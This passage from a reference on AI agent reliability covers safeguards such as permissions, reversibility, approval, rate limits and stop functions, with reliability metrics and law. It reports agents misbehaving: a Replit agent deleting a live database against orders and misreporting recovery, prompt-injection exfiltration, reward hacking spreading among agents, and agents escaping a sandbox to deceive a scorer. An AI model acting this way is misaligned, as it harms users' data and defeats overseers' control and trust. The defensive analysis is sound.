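Two inspectors reading the gateway's log would nearly always agree on whether the agent stayed within these limits. The limits also hold for requests nobody anticipated, because none of them depends on the model understanding its situation. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which the gateway checks each action the model proposes.

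Spending limits cap only financial losses. The agent could stay within every limit in the table and still cancel, over a weekend, the ride of every patient who emailed a question. Restoring the booking on Monday would not help someone who missed chemotherapy on Saturday. The hospital should also limit cancellations, for example to ten a day, and alert staff when the agent reaches that limit.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. An attacker could forge a patient's email address and tell the agent to send the patient's travel details elsewhere. Putting hostile instructions in text that the agent reads is called *prompt injection*. It works here because the agent can read strangers' messages, open private data and send emails. If the gateway sends replies only to the address on the booking, the attacker doesn't receive the details.

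### Success on average and success every time

Even within its limits, an agent may complete a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. Average success is the share of all runs that succeed. A stricter measure, written pass^*k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of *k* runs of the same task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

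An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight runs. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of individual runs. Developers often report a more flattering measure, pass@*k*, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs. For this agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%. Pass@*k* is useful when a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones, but not when each run has real consequences, such as issuing a refund.

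The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on each of ten kinds of request, and another might always succeed on nine kinds and always fail on the tenth. Both average 90%, but over eight runs the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second has 90%. The second agent is also much easier to manage, because the hospital can send the tenth kind of request to staff.

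### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded 24 other airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

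They divide reliability into four dimensions, the last of which they call safety but define more narrowly than elsewhere in this reference.

| Dimension | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task end the same way each time? | Low for all models; agents often failed to repeat a success |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when tools, formats or wording change? | Most coped well with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
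| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence show when it will fail? | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is the result? | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. The overall score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. It excludes safety because averaging could hide rare disasters.

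Part of this gap comes from how the study measures consistency. If *p̂* is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p̂* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five of five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five therefore becomes more capable but less consistent. The lower consistency is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave the agent unattended, because it is easier to plan around an agent that always fails at a task.

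Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to approach a task. The results may not hold for other kinds of work, since the study used only two benchmarks and one software setup for each. Developers have since released successors to the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act without review. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still save a programmer time, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that changes customer accounts by itself. Before giving an agent that kind of access, a company should test it on the company's own common requests, running each one several times and in several wordings.

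### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes software from users' descriptions. He posted his experience on X as it happened. More than a week into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

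| What went wrong | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|
| An agent developing software could change live data | Separate test and live databases, with the live password out of the agent's reach |
| The ban on changes existed only as an instruction to the model | A lock that makes the database reject changes |
| The destructive command ran immediately | A person's approval, or a delay before deletion becomes final |
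| The user had only the agent's false statement about recovery | A restore procedure that people have already tested |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, make restoration easier and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These remedies are better than a more strongly worded instruction because they work even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

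Similar accidents have happened since. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an agent had destroyed three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model, among others, while many people online blamed him, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

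Nobody knows how common such accidents are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and rated 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and people rarely post about tasks that go normally, so the collection can show what kinds of accident to plan for but not how often they occur.

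### Choosing the safeguards

The first safeguard, which engineers call *least privilege*, is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. Its main drawback is that some legitimate tasks fail because the agent lacks a permission. Staff who tire of these failures may give the agent an administrator's password, which removes the protection. A company can make that less tempting by recording each refusal and letting a manager grant one extra permission for an hour.

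Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that stay within the agent's permissions. A database can mark records as deleted but keep them for 30 days, and an email system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Backups should be kept in an account the agent cannot access, so that it cannot delete them. Staff should also practise restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

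The agent should wait for a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can undo. If only the eight riskiest of a day's 400 actions need approval, the office worker from the earlier example has two and a half minutes for each instead of three seconds, although automation bias can still lead people to approve bad actions. The request should show the action's effect, such as "permanently deletes 1,206 records from the live database". The gateway should work out that effect from the command, because an agent describing its own action may repeat the mistake that made it dangerous.

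Rate limits keep a fast error small if they count the records affected rather than the commands issued. One command can empty an entire table, so a limit of ten commands a minute would not have helped in the nine seconds PocketOS's agent took. A limit of ten deleted records a minute would block such a command.

The gateway should log every command, its result and the permission that allowed it, and store the log where the agent can't edit it. An agent's own explanation of an accident is generated text and can be false, as Lemkin found.

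A *stop function* should cut off the agent's access to its tools, because a message asking the model to stop works only if the model obeys. The makers of the booking agent could test this by starting 20 copies, stopping them all in the middle of a task and measuring how long commands keep reaching the database. They should check that any scheduled jobs and other agents the copies started have stopped too. They also need to check the effects of unfinished tasks. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a passenger's old ride but before booking the new one, the passenger is stranded, so the database should complete both changes or neither.

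### How often agents cheat

These safeguards have to work against honest mistakes and also against agents that sometimes satisfy the check on a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking* or cheating. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

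| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so that model may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between either model and the last two is far too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ widely, so a customer should repeat its own tests whenever a supplier replaces the model behind an agent.

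The rate is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheats 4% of the time in each. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would encounter far more cheating from the first model. The rate also does not measure how much damage the cheating does or how many tasks the agent completes honestly, so an agent that gave up on everything would presumably score 0%.

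A low cheating rate also does not mean that an agent resists attack. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating is hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program, rather than a reviewer, can detect when an agent uses one. The study also tests whether a written warning prevents cheating by methods the warning does not mention, which comes close to testing behavior under unforeseen conditions.

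Agents that work together can copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, although they rarely did so alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. The formula for pass^*k* assumes that runs are independent, so it can be badly wrong for such a team, in which one bad run can lead to many others. A company can reduce this risk by removing rejected work from the shared record so that other agents don't see it.

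Limits on access can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Before relying on the gateway, companies should therefore have a skilled team or another agent try to break through it.

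### Microsoft's draft code and unfinished work

Developers can also train models to stay within limits. Microsoft released a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment on 14 September 2026. The code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

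The second rule would leave some useful work unfinished. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handles 1,000 tasks a week and a rule blocks 60 of them. Working around the block would be harmless in 57 cases and damaging in three. If the agent stops every time, staff have to spend 20 hours finishing the 60 tasks, at 20 minutes each. Stopping every time is worth those hours if the average damaging workaround would take more than about seven hours to put right. Restoring a deleted customer database would easily take that long, unlike moving a file saved in the wrong folder.

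Companies can make these stops less disruptive by having the agent report which rule stopped it, so a person can change a bad rule or grant an exception. They should also count harmless failures separately from harmful ones, because an average success rate counts both the same. A developer who trains a model only to raise that rate does not reward it for stopping instead of causing harm.

The draft's rule would not prevent every accident described above. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test one may delete it without any sign that it is breaking a rule. Companies therefore still need permissions and backups, even if a model follows the code perfectly.

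### What the law requires of agents

No major jurisdiction seems to have binding reliability rules written specifically for agents. The EU's AI Act treats agents as AI systems, and its requirements depend mainly on what an agent is used for. An agent that manages shuttle bookings is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants normally is, so the rules on human oversight and robustness will apply to it from December 2027.

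Article 25 of the Act covers users who change a system's purpose. If the hospital bought a general office agent and used it to shortlist nurses for jobs, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the provider's testing and documentation duties, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not specify which passwords a customer should withhold from an agent.

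Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, published in January 2026, comes closer to the safeguards above. It advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can access, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

General law already covers some of the harm. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him.
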